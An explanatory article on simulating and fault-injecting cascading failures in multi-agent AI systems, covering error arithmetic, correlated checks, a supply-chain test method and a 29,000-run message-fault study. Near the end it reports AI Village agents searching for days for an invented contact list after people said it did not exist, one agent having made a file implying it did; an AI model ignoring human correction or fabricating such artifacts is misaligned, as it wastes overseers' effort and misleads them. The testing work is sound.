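# Simulating cascading failures in multi-agent AI systems before deployment, and the place of such tests in risk management

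## What a cascade simulation is, and the arithmetic of a chain of agents

A cascade simulation is a test in which developers run a multi-agent AI system, or a model of one, in an artificial environment to see whether a fault in one part spreads to the rest. An agent is a language model with tools, memory and instructions that takes actions towards a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share data, tools or tasks. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, result or piece of evidence to another, and faults mostly spread across handoffs.

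Companies have begun to build such systems because their departments already depend on one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from the Australian Gradient Institute, gives an example in which an HR agent processes a new hire, IT agents set up access and finance agents set up payroll. Suppose the HR agent misspells the job title in a note that no other agent reads. The failure stays in that agent. But if it enters the wrong salary grade and a finance agent sets up payroll from that entry, the failure is a cascade, because it began in one component and spread to another that depended on it. The finance agent did its own job correctly, so a test of that agent alone would find nothing wrong.

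How far a fault can travel depends on the topology, the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In a sequential system, each agent works on the output of the one before. In a hierarchical system, one agent hands out the tasks and collects the results, and in a flat system, the agents exchange messages with no agent in charge. Researchers do not use these names consistently. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that the hierarchical structure was the most robust to a faulty agent and that the linear one lost about four times as much performance. The paper attributes this to the top agent seeing several versions of the same answer. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor had only one worker, and the hierarchical system did about as badly as the sequential one. The paper's "flat" system was a sequential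 chain with an extra direct branch to the final decision, and it did far better than both. Having a second route for the information seems to matter more than having a hierarchy.

### Three tests that people confuse

Reid and colleagues reserve the word "simulation" for real agents in a virtual environment. The agents have the same models, prompts and tools they will have in deployment. Only their surroundings are artificial, such as a made-up order database or a mail server that sends nothing. The environment has to respond to the agents over many rounds, because what an agent does late in a task depends on the messages it has already received. Testers also have to repeat the simulation, because a language model's output varies between runs. A result holds only for the configuration that produced it, since rewording a prompt in effect creates a different agent.

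In fault injection, testers introduce a chosen fault at a chosen point in a running system and record what follows. They often do this inside a simulation, but they can also inject faults into a live system. A team can also simulate its agents under ordinary conditions and wait for errors to arise, though this is a poor way to find rare failures. Zhou and colleagues used software that intercepts a message after the sending agent has written it and before the receiving agent reads it. The software alters or withholds the message in the faulted run and passes it on unchanged in a matched clean run. Testers need the clean run to separate the damage done by the fault from failures the agents would have produced anyway.

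An abstract network model represents agents as nodes and handoffs as links, and uses a formula instead of a language model to determine how an error moves between them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces collaboration to a directed graph of dependencies and derives from it an early criterion for whether an error will grow. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) treats a sequence of agents as a Markov model, in which an error passes from one state to another at each step. Such models can also yield a reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one faulty agent causes to fail. They take almost no compute to run, but their output is only as good as the numbers assigned to the nodes, which have to come from outside the model.

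In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how real agents pass on errors. For each agent, they compared a clean run with a perturbed one, scored how much the agent's input and output had changed, and fitted a matrix that converts the first change into the second. Composing the matrices along the workflow predicts how strongly a fault at the start will alter the final output. Across three base models, the predicted ranking of test conditions correlated with the measured ranking at 0.84 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a regression straight from the initial fault to the final output. The predicted sizes were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model like this can help a team decide which workflows to examine first, but the team still has to run the agents to learn how bad the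 damage would be.

### Six agents in a row

The simplest model is a chain in which every agent must be right for the result to be right. If each of *n* agents is independently right with probability *p*, the chain is right with probability *p*^*n*. A chain of six agents that are each right 95% of the time is therefore right about 74% of the time (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74). A team that tested the agents one by one would see each fail on about one task in twenty, but more than a quarter of the full runs would fail.

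If a check at each handoff catches and corrects half the errors, each agent's effective error rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, and the chain is right with probability 0.975^6, or about 86%. This counts delivery of the final result as a sixth handoff. Without a check there, the probability is about 84%.

Agents don't always correct the errors their checks catch. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured ten agents that work through a computer's command line and check their own output. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agent repaired it in only 49% of cases. If the checks in the six-agent chain catch half the errors and the agents repair half of those, the chain finishes with a right result about 80% of the time. An error that is caught but not repaired is still less dangerous than an uncaught one, provided the system stops or raises a warning. An uncaught error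 can become a silent failure, a wrong outcome that raises no alarm when it occurs.

The arithmetic also assumes that no agent further down the chain repairs an earlier error and that errors are independent of one another.

The 74% figure is too low because it assumes that no agent repairs an earlier error. If each later agent corrects one in ten of the wrong inputs it receives, accuracy after six agents is about 79%. In a very long chain it levels off near 67% instead of falling towards zero, because repairs come to balance new errors. Real systems do repair some errors. When Yu and colleagues placed a factual error in the input of a single agent, final accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over six workflows. The drop may be small partly because accuracy was sometimes low to begin with. In two of the workflows, one of their models answered only 34% to 38% of questions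 correctly before the error was added. Among the runs by Zhou and colleagues in which a fault had demonstrably altered the agents' later work, about one in ten still succeeded.

Independence is harder to judge because the calculation assumes it in two places, and a wrong assumption shifts the result in opposite directions. The first place is between agents along the chain. If all six make their errors on the same 5% of tasks, the chain is right 95% of the time, well above the 74% expected if their errors are independent. Real agents fall somewhere between, since a planner and a programmer do different work but may both fail on the same unusual request.

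The effect on checks is the opposite. A check helps only when it succeeds on a task that the agent got wrong, and a check that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. If it shares all of them, it catches nothing, and the 86% falls back to 74% if the agents' own errors remain independent. Software engineers call this common-mode failure, a term that *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) takes from Knight and Leveson's work on separately written programs that fail on the same inputs. The paper cautions that giving the second agent a fresh context may not be enough, because both agents still share the same training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a stronger claim about security, that a model disposed to overlook a vulnerability when writing code is also disposed to overlook it when testing that code.

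*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites Tsui (2025), which found across 14 open models that 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its self-check, although the same models caught the same errors when somebody else presented them. With that survival rate in the chain, the result is about 82%, even if the agents repair everything they catch. A team should therefore measure how well a check works on the errors its own agents make, because planted errors from elsewhere will make the check look better than it is.

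Han shows why adding more checks of the same kind does not solve the problem. Suppose each wrong answer has its own probability α of slipping past a check. The share that slips past *k* checks is the average of α^*k*, which is larger than the average of α raised to the power *k* whenever α differs between errors. For example, a check that always catches the same half of all errors and never catches the other half has an average catch rate of 50%. If two such checks were independent, they would let through 25% of errors, but they let through 50%, and so do ten. In Han's less extreme example, answers are wrong half the time and a check catches 70% of the errors, with a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% that independence predicts. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured on a deployed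 system, but the effect is hard to avoid because the errors that get past the first check are disproportionately those that fool checks of that kind.

Using a different model to check the work helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge product data, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a test with 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. Song's evidence is weak because it comes from a single author and some session records are of uncertain origin. The second model may also simply have been the better reviewer.

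Using models from different developers does not restore independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of effectively independent votes among *k* judges is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found on one leaderboard of 71 models that when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by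 chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Both studies used short questions with fixed answers, so their exact figures should not be applied to handoffs between agents. But both found correlated errors, which is enough reason for a risk team to demonstrate independence rather than assume it.

Correlated error also produces failures that look like cascades, even though no agent has misled another. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, that miss the same new kind of fraud because they share a weakness. Their agreement looks like confirmation. A test that injects a fault at one agent will not reveal the shared weakness, so testers also need to give the same misleading input to every agent at once. When Yu and colleagues did so, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

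### Where fault injection came from, and what language models change

Fault injection is much older than language-model agents. It comes from dependable computing, the field concerned with systems that keep working when parts fail, where engineers needed a way to study failures too rare or dangerous to wait for. Zhou and colleagues trace the method from early tools that emulated hardware faults in a processor's memory, through network emulators that lose, delay or duplicate real traffic, to tools that disturb the messages between the small services of a large website. Chaos engineering extended the method to production systems, injecting controlled faults to confirm that the systems tolerate realistic failures.

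Damaged messages tend to be harder to detect between agents than in conventional software. Conventional programs exchange messages with a fixed structure, so a checksum or a format rule can expose many kinds of damage, and the program can ask for the message again. Agents often exchange ordinary prose. If a fault removes the sentence that states a spending limit, the remaining text is still good English, so the next agent has no broken format to reject and carries on without the limit. Older tools mostly check whether a message arrived intact. With agents, testers also have to compare what the message meant before and after the fault, and then follow the altered content through the work of later agents.

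### Identifying, analysing and evaluating a risk

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, divides risk assessment into three phases, which Reid and colleagues set out. Identification asks what could happen, and it produces a list of failure modes, the specific ways in which the system can fail. Analysis asks what a team can measure about the likelihood and impact of each. Evaluation asks whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. The last term causes trouble, because AI developers call almost any technical test of a model an evaluation. (The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the American counterpart, divides the work into four functions instead: govern, map, measure and manage.)

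A cascade simulation is used for risk identification and analysis. A run can reveal a route for an error that nobody had thought of, and repeated runs show how often an error takes that route and how much damage it does. In risk evaluation, the people who own the risk have to decide whether a chain that is right 86% of the time is good enough, and they need to know which assumptions went into that figure. Their answer will differ between a system that drafts product descriptions for an editor and one that pays invoices.

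## The Gradient Institute's method: simulating one forecasting error in a supply chain

Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for multi-agent systems, because agents can have far too many possible exchanges to test one prompt at a time. To show how a team would use a simulation, they describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose agents turn one misread number into millions of dollars of unwanted commitments. They did not build or run the system, so the example illustrates a procedure without providing results.

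### From 10.5K to 105K

The manufacturer has four agents. A forecasting agent predicts how much of each product will sell, a procurement agent orders raw materials to match, a planning agent schedules the factory, and a logistics agent books transport and storage. The forecasting agent handles difficult work well, such as predicting seasonal trends. But in a fourth-quarter sales report it misreads a bar chart label of "10.5K units" as "105K units", an error that a person would probably notice at once. Reid and colleagues call this a "spiky" capability profile, meaning that a language model can do expert work on one task and fail at an easier, related one.

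The procurement agent calculates the materials needed for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices. The planning agent takes workers off other product lines and books overtime. The logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time the managers notice, the company has disrupted its other products and signed contracts it cannot fulfil.

The planning agent receives two messages, the inflated forecast and a confirmation that the materials are on their way. They agree only because the procurement agent based its order on the forecast. A check for agreement between the messages would therefore miss the error. To catch it, the planning agent would have to compare the forecast with something outside the chain, such as last year's sales.

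The scenario depends on agents mostly accepting what other agents send them, and there is some evidence that they do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

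### Building the simulated company

A simulation needs an environment, the agents, the infrastructure that connects them and the controls that constrain them. For the manufacturer, the environment includes the sales reports, the suppliers and a factory with limited capacity. Placing an order must cost money and lead to a delivery. Designers can write rules for these results from their knowledge of the business, or have a predictive model or another language model generate the results.

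The agents run exactly as they will in deployment, so giving an agent a new prompt or tool requires a new test. The infrastructure consists of the message system and the shared databases. If the real planning agent looks up delivery confirmations in a database, the simulated agent should too, because a stale or missing record is itself a possible fault.

The simulation needs realistic controls, including guardrails, access limits, monitoring and rules for intervening, though teams may be tempted to leave them out. For example, if a manager has to approve any order above $50,000, a simulation without the manager will exaggerate the damage because the 105,000-unit order would go straight through. The simulation will also understate the damage if its manager reads every order more carefully than a real one would.

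Once the simulation works, the team can vary any part of it. Reid and colleagues suggest letting the agents run without interference to see what develops, making small changes to the configuration to see whether the outcome changes, and varying the number of agents. They also suggest deliberately disabling a tool, cutting off communication or adding a malfunctioning agent. The manufacturer could simulate the same forecasting error with and without a control to measure how much the control reduces losses.

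### Testing each agent, then the chain

Reid and colleagues begin with the individual agents and ask which capability would have stopped the error at each point. The forecasting agent needs to read numbers off charts reliably. The procurement and planning agents need to recognise that a request is ten times the usual size. The logistics agent needs to check whether the factory could physically produce the volume it is about to ship. Any of these would have interrupted the cascade, but the logistics agent acts last, after the rush orders have gone out, so even a perfect check there would save only the cost of the trucks and warehouses.

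The team then measures the agents' capabilities. It tests most of them against records of past requests. For the forecasting agent, it uses business reports with different chart styles, colours, axis scales, label positions and image quality, and counts the numbers the agent extracts correctly. It also gives this agent the same quantity in several formats, such as "105K", "105,000", "105 000" and "105.000,00", to find out which cause errors. These formats all show the wrong number, because the original mistake was losing the decimal point in "10.5K". The team should therefore also include "10.5K" in small or blurred type.

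The team then injects the fault by planting the figure of 105K units in an isolated simulation and letting the agents continue. It calculates the total cost in dollars that results from this single wrong data cell, counting unnecessary materials, overtime and logistics contracts. Reid and colleagues call this total the financial amplification factor.

The Gradient Institute does not specify what to divide that total by to get a factor. One option is the loss on materials alone. If each of the 94,500 surplus units requires $10 of materials, that loss is $945,000. If the run also generates $300,000 of overtime and $255,000 of transport and storage, the total is $1.5 million, so the agents after procurement have multiplied the loss by about 1.6. Another team might divide by the cost of correcting the cell, which is close to zero, and report a factor in the hundreds of thousands. The dollar total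 is easier to compare between systems. The team should also subtract the costs of a run without the error, since a normal quarter may involve some overtime.

Finally, the team shows the resulting plans to a human supply-chain manager and measures how long the manager takes to trace the problem back to the false figure using the system's own interface (the "time to discovery"). A long time is a sign that the logs or screens are inadequate, even if every agent has improved.

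But timing starts only when somebody gives the manager a set of strange plans, and in the story, most of the damage occurs before anybody suspects anything. A team would learn more by recording both the time from the injected error to the first suspicion and the time from that suspicion to finding the source. The agents keep spending money during both periods, but only the second depends on how well the manager can search the logs.

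### Five kinds of validity

Reid and colleagues want teams to judge every such test by its validity, meaning whether it measures what the team thinks it does and supports the conclusions the team draws. They distinguish five kinds of validity, following Salaudeen and colleagues. The table applies each kind to the manufacturer.

| Kind of validity | What the team has to establish | How the supply-chain test could fall short |
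|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the relevant cases | Every test chart shows one product, while real reports show twelve |
| Criterion | The scores track a trusted standard or real outcomes | Agents that score better on charts make just as many forecasting errors in use |
| Construct | The measurement captures what the team cares about | The team counts warnings from the procurement agent, which places the orders anyway |
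| External | The results hold in other settings, including real use | Simulated suppliers accept cancellations that real suppliers refuse |
| Consequential | The team knows what happens if people rely on the test and it is wrong | Managers stop reading large orders because the system passed |

External validity is the hardest kind of validity for a simulation to achieve, because the simplifications that make it practical also remove causes of failure. Developers often give simulated agents tidy, structured data. If the forecasting agent receives its sales figures as a table instead of a bar chart, it cannot make the chart-reading error that started the cascade. A short simulation can also miss behaviour that develops only after the agents adapt to one another. An agent with three tools in the test may choose badly among thirty in deployment.

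Adding detail does not necessarily fix this. A more detailed simulation may look more like supply chains in general but be harder to match to this company's, because every new feature needs realistic values. For example, a team that adds forty simulated suppliers has to decide how often each one delivers late.

Reid and colleagues apply these terms somewhat inconsistently. They define consequential validity in terms of the effects of using a test, but in the supply-chain example they describe the financial amplification factor as a measure of the system's consequential validity, even though it measures the cost of the failure. A team that confuses the two could carefully estimate the cost of a bad forecast without considering what would happen if the simulation wrongly cleared the system for release.

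### Four stages of exposure

Since no test before deployment can settle these questions, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, with the system's mistakes able to do more harm at each one. The team first uses simplified scenarios to test how the agents coordinate. It then runs the system in a sandbox, an isolated environment with realistic constraints, where the manufacturer's agents might work on a copy of the company's data and send orders that reach nobody. Next, it runs a limited real-world pilot with extra human supervision, perhaps for one product line. Finally, it deploys the system fully, with monitoring for known failures and some way to detect unknown ones.

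Each stage also checks the one before it. If the procurement agent questions nearly all inflated forecasts in the sandbox but only half in the pilot, something about the sandbox was wrong, and the team should find out what before going further.

The extra supervision during the pilot can hide failures that will appear once people step back, a weakness that Reid and colleagues mention only in a footnote. A buyer who approves every order during the pilot will probably stop the order for 105,000 units. The company would then have evidence about its buyer but very little about how the agents behave without one. To learn more about the agents, it could record each order as they first proposed it and count the errors before the buyer corrects them.

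### The safety factor

Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor for teams that need a numerical estimate of the failure rate in deployment. The team multiplies the fraction *p* of simulated runs that fail by a factor *n*. This factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and larger for a complex one. They do not explain how to choose a specific value.

The choice of *n* can decide whether the system is released. Suppose 2% of the manufacturer's simulated runs end in a cascade, and the company will accept up to 5%. The system passes with *n* = 2, which gives an estimate of 4%, but fails with *n* = 3, which gives 6%. The simulation provides no basis for choosing between these values, so the company should at least fix *n* before it sees the results.

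The formula also breaks down when many runs fail or none do. If 30% of runs fail and *n* is 5, the estimated failure rate is 150%, which is impossible. A team can avoid this by multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. Multiplying odds of 0.3 to 0.7 by five gives a failure rate of about 68%. The two methods nearly agree for small rates. With the same *n*, 2% becomes 10% when the team multiplies the probability and 9.3% when it multiplies the odds. If no run fails, *p* is zero, and the estimate stays at zero however little the team trusts its simulation.

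A pilot could give some evidence about *n*. If 2% of simulated runs fail and 6 of the first 100 pilot runs fail, the ratio is 3. But six failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, so *n* could be anywhere from about 1 to 6, even if the simulated rate is treated as exact. The extra supervision in the pilot may also lower the ratio. The estimate is still better than a guess, and it improves as the pilot goes on.

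### What 300 clean runs prove

A team that sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is 0.99% for 300 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit.

So 300 clean runs do not rule out a failure rate of about 1%. If the manufacturer forecasts 40 products every week, it makes 2,080 forecasts a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean about 21 cascades. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 clean runs, and for 0.01% about 30,000. The 1% limit is also a better starting point for the safety factor than the observed rate of zero, and with *n* = 5 the team would plan for a failure rate of up to 5%.

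The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and representative, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose the team has 30 sales reports and runs each of them ten times. If the outcome depends entirely on the report, because the agent either can or cannot read a given chart, the team has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is 9.5%. Running one report 300 times would reveal almost nothing about how the agent handles other reports.

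Teams often use another language model to judge whether each run failed. Reid and colleagues advise them to compare its judgments with those of human annotators first, and to repeat the comparison whenever the system changes meaningfully. If the judging model misses half the failures, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. Asking the agents to explain their actions is not a reliable substitute, because an agent's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its action.

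### Why injected faults are quicker, and what they leave out

Suppose the forecasting agent misreads one report in 1,000, and the other agents turn 60% of these misreadings into a cascade. The team would see a cascade in about one of every 1,700 ordinary runs, and would need roughly 5,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it plants the misreading itself, it has a 97% chance of seeing a cascade within four runs. Reid and colleagues don't include this calculation, but they also advise that adversarial tests and deliberate interventions suit rare failures better than many repetitions under normal conditions.

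Fault injection saves time because the team does not have to wait for the first error, but for the same reason it does not measure how often that error happens. If 30 of 50 injected errors lead to a cascade, the team can estimate that between 45% and 74% of such errors will spread. To estimate how often cascades will occur, the team has to multiply this share by an error rate from elsewhere, such as the chart-reading test or the pilot's logs. If the agent misreads one report in 1,000, the observed 60% implies that 0.06% of reports will lead to a cascade, rising to 0.6% if it misreads one in 100.

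This also affects the safety factor, because a failure rate from runs with injected faults is not the *p* in the formula. The faults are far more common in the test than they will be in use, so multiplying the 60% by any factor would not give a useful estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

A simple comparison with past orders would catch a tenfold jump in demand, but it may miss a smaller error, such as the agent reading 10.5K as 12.5K. The company would then buy too much material every quarter without anyone noticing. A team that tests only the tenfold error could conclude that its checks work when they catch only the easy cases. It should inject errors of several sizes and record the smallest one the checks catch.

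Developers with a deadline have little reason to look for difficult cases. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the people who attack the system either work independently of the development team or have incentives to stress-test it thoroughly.

### Oversight once the system is running

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned both Gradient Institute reports. It published the second in August 2026, as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The second report covers systems like the manufacturer's, in which one organisation governs every agent, as well as agents that deal with other organisations or with strangers on the open internet. Its testing method is largely the same as the first report's. Reid and colleagues again recommend starting in a sandbox and adding complexity gradually. They also suggest injecting faults at handoffs and in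 memory, tools and outside services to see whether the system contains, amplifies or recovers from them. They acknowledge a wide gap between what teams evaluate before deployment and what happens afterwards.

They also consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents is still rare, apart from coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. They had not seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, as the invented manufacturer does. Companies also seldom publish the failures they discover internally. A risk team will therefore find very little evidence from other companies on which to base its safety factor.

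The 2026 report's largest addition concerns the people who are supposed to catch errors during operation. Agents can act faster than a person can intervene and produce more decisions than a person can read. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each order can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If the agents send 400, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers in this position come to trust the system too much and approve requests by reflex, and that this can continue for a long time before a serious error gets through.

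They suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, which leaves people more time for the rest. Reviewers also need the authority to stop the agents and roll back their actions.

Among the automated controls, Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs highly. These require agents to fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. Structured handoffs alone would not have helped the manufacturer, because 105,000 is a valid entry in a quantity field. The company would also need a rule that compares the entry with past sales.

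The most useful addition to the 2025 method is a test of the reviewers. The company adds known errors to the requests awaiting approval and measures how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. If it uses cases from past activity, it first has people with enough time and resources determine the right answers. Unlike the manager in the 2025 exercise, these reviewers do not know that there is something to find, which is much closer to real conditions. The company can also use the result in the simulation. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors on a busy day, the simulated manager should catch 40% too.

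Finding an error does not always stop it, though. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file whose name suggested the list existed. People discovered the error quickly and told the agents repeatedly that there was no such list, but four agents searched for it over four days. Each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. A simulation should therefore also measure how long agents take to stop after someone tells them about an error.

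Even stopping the agents may come too late. Once an order has reached a supplier, the manufacturer cannot reverse it without the supplier's cooperation, so restoring its own system to an earlier state does not recover the money. If the supplier uses an agent to process orders, that agent is part of the system too, but the manufacturer cannot inspect it or copy it into a simulation. The team can use a stand-in, but must guess how the real agent would respond to a rush order for ten times the usual amount.

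## A study of 29,000 runs with faults in the messages between agents

The Gradient Institute's supply-chain example describes a method but reports no results. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published results from a related method. They ran multi-agent systems more than 29,000 times, damaged, delayed or withheld a message in most of the runs, and recorded whether the system still completed its task. In these experiments the sending agent worked normally and the fault arose as the message travelled to the next agent, whereas the manufacturer's cascade began when its forecasting agent misread a chart.

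### Tasks, agents and faults

The 100 tasks come from five domains. Three domains use WebArena, a set of artificial websites that includes a shop, a site administration panel and a discussion forum modelled on Reddit. The fourth is SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software projects, and the fifth is TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. Each model had its own provider and serving set-up, so differences in results between models may not be due to the models alone.

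In the sequential system, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and a fourth agent makes the final decision. The flat system adds a direct branch from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical system, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.

Zhou and colleagues injected faults at three points:

- an action request, which carries an instruction or a tool request
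- an observation, which returns the result from a tool or website
- an evidence handoff, which passes the worker's finished result to the agent that verifies it or decides

They left the opening message of each task alone, because blocking it could stop the agents from starting at all.

The interceptor sits between sender and receiver and can withhold a message, delay it, replace it with an old one, remove part of it or change its content. It does not alter the agents' reasoning, their tools or their calls to the model provider. The software then compares the original message with what arrived to confirm that the fault took effect. Some runs end before reaching the targeted message, and these do not count.

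The main experiment had one clean condition and six fault conditions. Every combination of task, model and topology ran three times under each condition, giving 2,700 runs per condition and 18,900 in total. One fault withheld an action request, and the other five affected the evidence handoff. Of the 16,200 runs scheduled to receive a fault, 15,882 did. The study's other runs tested faults in observations (5,400), disturbances in the underlying network (3,780) and ways of protecting the system (1,098).

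The network runs show the limits of testing agents only by disturbing the connection. In 36.0% of the disturbed runs, the receiving agent showed no symptom that the software tracked. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Corrupting data packets never led an agent to accept altered content, so a team has to change the message itself to learn how agents handle such content.

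### A message with three fields missing

One of the forum tasks shows how a fault can pass unnoticed. The worker found the answer and wrote a message with its supporting evidence. The interceptor removed three evidence fields that the task's rules required and delivered the rest. The message was still well formed, and the verifier accepted it when it should have refused it. The work went on, the log recorded no detection or attempt to recover, and the run failed.

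The answer was correct, but the run failed because the task also required the expected evidence, which never reached the verifier. Whether this should count as a failure depends on how the answer will be used. An auditor who has to justify a payment needs the invoice as well as the amount, while a person looking up a book title may not care about the evidence. For teams that only need right answers, the study's failure rates are too high by the share of runs like this one.

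### How often a fault ended in failure

Of the 15,882 faults, 89.4% had a recorded consequence later in the run, such as a plan that drifted or a step that an agent could not complete. When a fault altered a message's content, the researchers counted a consequence only if a later agent accepted or used the altered content. The task failed in 80.2% of the runs, while 1,457 runs succeeded despite a recorded consequence.

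The 80.2% failure rate is an average over three topologies with very different results. The sequential system failed in 96.7% of its faulted runs, the hierarchical one in 96.8% and the flat one in 47.0%. Under these faults, a team should therefore expect a simple chain of agents to fail much more often than the average, and a system with a second route to fail much less often.

The faults caused most of the failures, although some of these tasks would have failed anyway. Among faulted runs whose matched clean run succeeded, the sequential and hierarchical systems failed 96.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model, and the flat system failed 36.8% to 61.6% of the time.

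The most harmful fault also varied with the task. In the flat system, altered content ruined 99.6% of the shopping runs but only 3.1% of the software repairs. Missing content ruined 53.0% of the shopping runs and all of the software repairs. Zhou and colleagues explain that the software tasks need explicit evidence for the final decision, so they fail when a piece is missing. In the shopping tasks, they say, an agent may already have completed the purchase or other action before the fault changes the evidence for it. A team that tests only one of these faults could badly misjudge its system.

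### Silent failures

In 8,335 cases, the logs were detailed enough to tell whether the failure had been silent. In 1,722 of these (20.7%), the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and failed later. This share depends heavily on the fault.

| Fault | What the next agent receives | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|---|
| Partial content | A well-formed message that lacks required evidence | 76.2% |
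| Altered content | A readable message with the wrong information | 26.3% |
| Stale replay | An old message in place of the current one | 10.0% |
| Missing action request | Nothing | 2.3% |
| Missing evidence handoff | Nothing | 0% |
| Missed deadline | Nothing in time | 0% |

A missing message tends to stop the work or trigger a timeout, which people can see, but an agent that receives an incomplete message can carry on working, so the fault is easier to miss.

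Partial content accounts for 69.6% of the silent failures. Without it, the share of failures that were silent would be about 8% instead of 20.7%. The researchers chose how often each fault occurred, so the 20.7% reflects their choice as well as the agents' behaviour. That figure also leaves out roughly 4,400 failures with incomplete records. The true share could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of those were silent, to about 48%, if all of them were.

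Studies of failures that arose without injected faults report higher figures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classed about 75% of its recorded failures as silent, meaning the system returned a plausible answer that was wrong or too incomplete to use. Exceptions and timeouts made up about 8%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six systems and found that an agent, tool or verifier had flagged a deviation in only 31% of them. A language model made these judgements, and people have not yet judged a sample of the same runs for comparison.

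The gap is unsurprising. Half of the faults in the main experiment withheld or delayed a message, and those are the faults that systems detect. Agents that fail on their own more often produce a bad answer than no answer.

Studies also differ in how they define silent failure and which runs they use as the denominator. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of coding agents, about 17% of all runs, not just failed ones. It counted programs that passed their tests but left out a security measure. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 15.6% of the faulted runs with complete records, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because the two studies measure such different things. A risk team should not use any of these percentages as a general rate of silent failure, but it can use the method and report the result separately for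 each fault.

In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. When an agent did respond, it never fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem. So a simulation that records only whether a warning appeared will overrate a system whose agents ignore warnings.

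### Why a second route for the evidence helped

With faults in the messages, the flat system completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential system and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the flat system's extra branch, which leaves the worker before the interceptor acts and so carries an undamaged copy of the evidence to the deciding agent.

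When the evidence handoff went missing, switching from the sequential to the flat system turned 584 failed runs into successes and caused no new failures, a gain of 66.5 percentage points. When the handoff arrived with altered content, the gain was 42.3 points. The gain was below one point when the fault was in an action request or an observation, because these faults occurred before the worker had produced its evidence and both systems therefore relied on the same damaged information.

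The second route did not always help even at the evidence handoff. In the shopping tasks, the flat system's success rate after a missing handoff ranged from 0% to 53.3% across the three models.

A system without a spare route can sometimes recover if its agents later receive another observation. In the site administration tasks, agents read tables of data in a loop. When an observation went missing, the sequential and hierarchical systems still completed 34.7% to 75.9% of their tasks. The researchers traced 110 of these runs with the DeepSeek model. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. When an evidence handoff went missing, the loop had already ended, no agent called a tool again, and no run succeeded.

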